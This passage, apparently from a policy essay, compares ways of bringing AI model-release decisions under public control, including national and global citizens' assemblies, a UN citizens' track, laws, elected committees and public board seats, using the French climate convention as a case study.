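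Landemore and Tang conclude that the companies need assurance more than they need a world government to force them. Assurance requires verification, which embedded evaluators could partly provide, and a witness whom all sides believe. Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators hired by AI companies could reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. An assembly that belonged to neither side might be more believable.

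This reasoning is weak where it assumes that everyone prefers the stag. If racing ahead while the others slow down were worth 5 instead of 3, a company would race even if it trusted its rivals completely. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. President Trump seems to see the contest with China this way. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". An honest witness can resolve mistrust between rivals, but it can't persuade a government that wants to win to slow down.

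An assembly might still make racing less attractive by showing politicians what their own people want. In the five American polls that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and an assembly could show what Chinese people want only if their government let them take part and speak freely.

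### A citizens' track at the United Nations

A global assembly would need somebody to listen to it. In August 2025, the United Nations created two bodies that could do so, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where countries discuss how to manage the technology. At the first dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, a coalition that includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the University of Sheffield launched a campaign for a "citizens' track".

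In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies describes a citizens' track that would connect local discussions around the world with international meetings. Communities would hold their own assemblies on AI, and UN bodies would create "docking points", fixed places in their proceedings where officials have to hear and consider the results. Before the dialogue, Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) also asked for the scientific panel's report to address gaps in the evidence.

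The campaign has shown that many people can take part. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes a collection of more than 80 public exercises on AI from the past five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. These figures don't measure how often the exercises changed a decision, and the record of the company exercises is discouraging. In September 2026 the campaign was still designing a toolkit for community assemblies.

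A network of local discussions would be cheaper than flying people to one meeting, and more people could speak their own language. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, doubts the calls for a global assembly and argues for local deliberation. Local deliberation suits questions such as whether a town's schools should use AI. It suits decisions about open-weight models less well, because a town in Kenya and a town in Canada could reach opposite conclusions about a model that will be available in both.

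The docking points would also lead to the Global Dialogue, which has little power over a release. It can't order Anthropic to open access to a model or stop Moonshot from publishing one. Landemore compares the global principles she hopes for with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. A declaration can change what people expect of developers, but that may take decades, and AI changes much faster.

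### Laws, elected committees and seats on the board

A legislature can bring release decisions under public control by passing a law, without an assembly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei suggests that American legislation should require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how far AI may improve itself without people in control, and a slower pace at the frontier. A law binds every developer in the country, and voters can remove the people who passed it. Passing a law takes longer than holding an assembly, but officials can then use it within hours.

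Elected legislators could help oversee decisions that involve secrets. A small committee of them could hear classified evidence about a jailbreak in a closed session and question the official who shut down the model. Unlike members of a panel chosen by lot, they answer to voters. But those in the president's party may not want to embarrass the president.

Public seats on a company's board would bring outsiders closest to the decision. One Project's *How to Make AI* proposes a related step, public ownership of governing stakes in powerful AI companies. A public director would know about a release before it happened and could read the secret test results. But on a board of nine, the other seven directors could outvote two public ones, and confidentiality rules could stop the two from explaining their objections to anyone. Directors also usually owe their duty to the company, so the law would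 have to let public directors put public safety first.

| Design | Can it act within days? | Can it handle secrets? | Are people abroad included? | Can voters remove the members? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Yes, through officials, once it exists | Yes, through officials | No | Yes |
| Elected committee | Sometimes | Yes, in closed sessions | No | Yes |
| Public seats on a company's board | Yes | Yes, but members may be unable to speak out | Only if the rules provide for it | Only if the public elects them |
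| National citizens' assembly | No, but it can set rules in advance | Mostly through summaries | No | No |
| Global citizens' assembly | No, but it can set principles | Mostly through summaries | Yes | No |

The designs can work together. In the hospital example, an assembly proposed the rules, parliament made them law and an official applied them. But the Canadian hospital that lost Fable 5 would still have had no representative in any American body, which is why people who apply the all-affected principle keep returning to the idea of a global body.

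### Whom do the members answer to?

Unlike politicians, members of an assembly make no promises that voters can punish them for breaking, and Lafont points out that they represent only themselves. Deliberation is partly meant to change their minds, and it often does so drastically, so people who weren't there can't predict what the assembly will decide or be sure that they would agree. Lafont therefore opposes letting assemblies make binding decisions, though she supports other uses of them.

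In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont also warns about assemblies that only advise. Suppose 65% of voters support a policy on its merits, and others who know nothing about it vote the same way because an assembly recommended it. The policy might then pass with 80%, and its opponents would seem much more isolated than they are.

One reply is that trusting an assembly need not be blind. If an assembly resembles the public and splits 65 to 35, a citizen who knows nothing else has about a 65% chance that she would have sided with the majority after the same discussion. Lafont accepts Robert Goodin's similar point that deferring to a majority isn't blind if a person does so because it gives her the best chance of getting her way. But the 65% is an average, and a woman whose son depends on an old hospital scanner has reason to think her own chance is lower.

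A better reply is to give somebody accountable the final decision. Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) suggests pairing an assembly chosen by lot with an elected chamber, so that the public can examine each proposal before it becomes law. This would put the assembly at about level 2 on the Democracy Levels scale. The pairing answers much of Lafont's objection, but it lets politicians weaken whatever the assembly proposes.

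### What happened to the French climate convention?

In France, for example, 150 residents chosen by lot began work in October 2019 on how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", and by June 2020 they had produced 149.

Macron rejected three proposals almost at once, including a tax on dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways. Others survived in a weaker form. The members had wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the climate law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours. A referendum on adding environmental protection to the constitution never took place because the two houses of parliament couldn't agree on the wording. When the members met again in February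 2021 to judge the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

The convention influenced a national law, which is more than any AI company's consultation has done. Elected politicians are entitled to reject advice, as Lafont would insist, but Macron's mistake was to promise more than he was willing or able to deliver. A government that calls an assembly on AI could make a smaller promise and put it in law. The law could require parliament to vote on each recommendation within, say, three months, and ministers to publish their reasons for any change. This would make the assembly harder to ignore while leaving politicians free to disagree with it.

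Sponsors can also steer an assembly through the question they set and the experts they choose. The question "How quickly should we publish this model?" excludes the answer "never". The choice of experts can do as much damage, and members may not notice because they don't know who is missing. The sponsor could let supporters and critics of open weights each choose some of the speakers, publish the briefing material for outsiders to check, and allow members to call their own witnesses and add questions. Someone would still have to make the first choices, and for a release decision that should not be the developer.

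### What if a developer elsewhere releases anyway?

Suppose a citizens' assembly in France decides that nobody should publish the weights of a model that can break into hospital computer systems, and Moonshot publishes the weights of one in Beijing. The French rule would do little to protect patients, and French companies would lose business by obeying it. This is the hardest objection to any national rule, and it applies equally to laws made by elected politicians.

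A national rule still has some effect, because it leaves fewer developers free to act on the most optimistic judgement. It also gives the government something to offer in negotiations. The United States and China have already set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in his November essay. The hotline falls far short of an agreement about weights, but governments would need a channel like it to negotiate such an agreement.

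An assembly could also plan for its rule failing. It could recommend that if anyone publishes a comparable model abroad, hospitals and power companies immediately get the best hosted model available and money for repairs. It could also say whether domestic developers may then publish their own weights or must first show that doing so would add little to the danger. Citizens can make these judgements about risk and fairness months in advance, so officials would have a plan ready when the foreign weights appeared.
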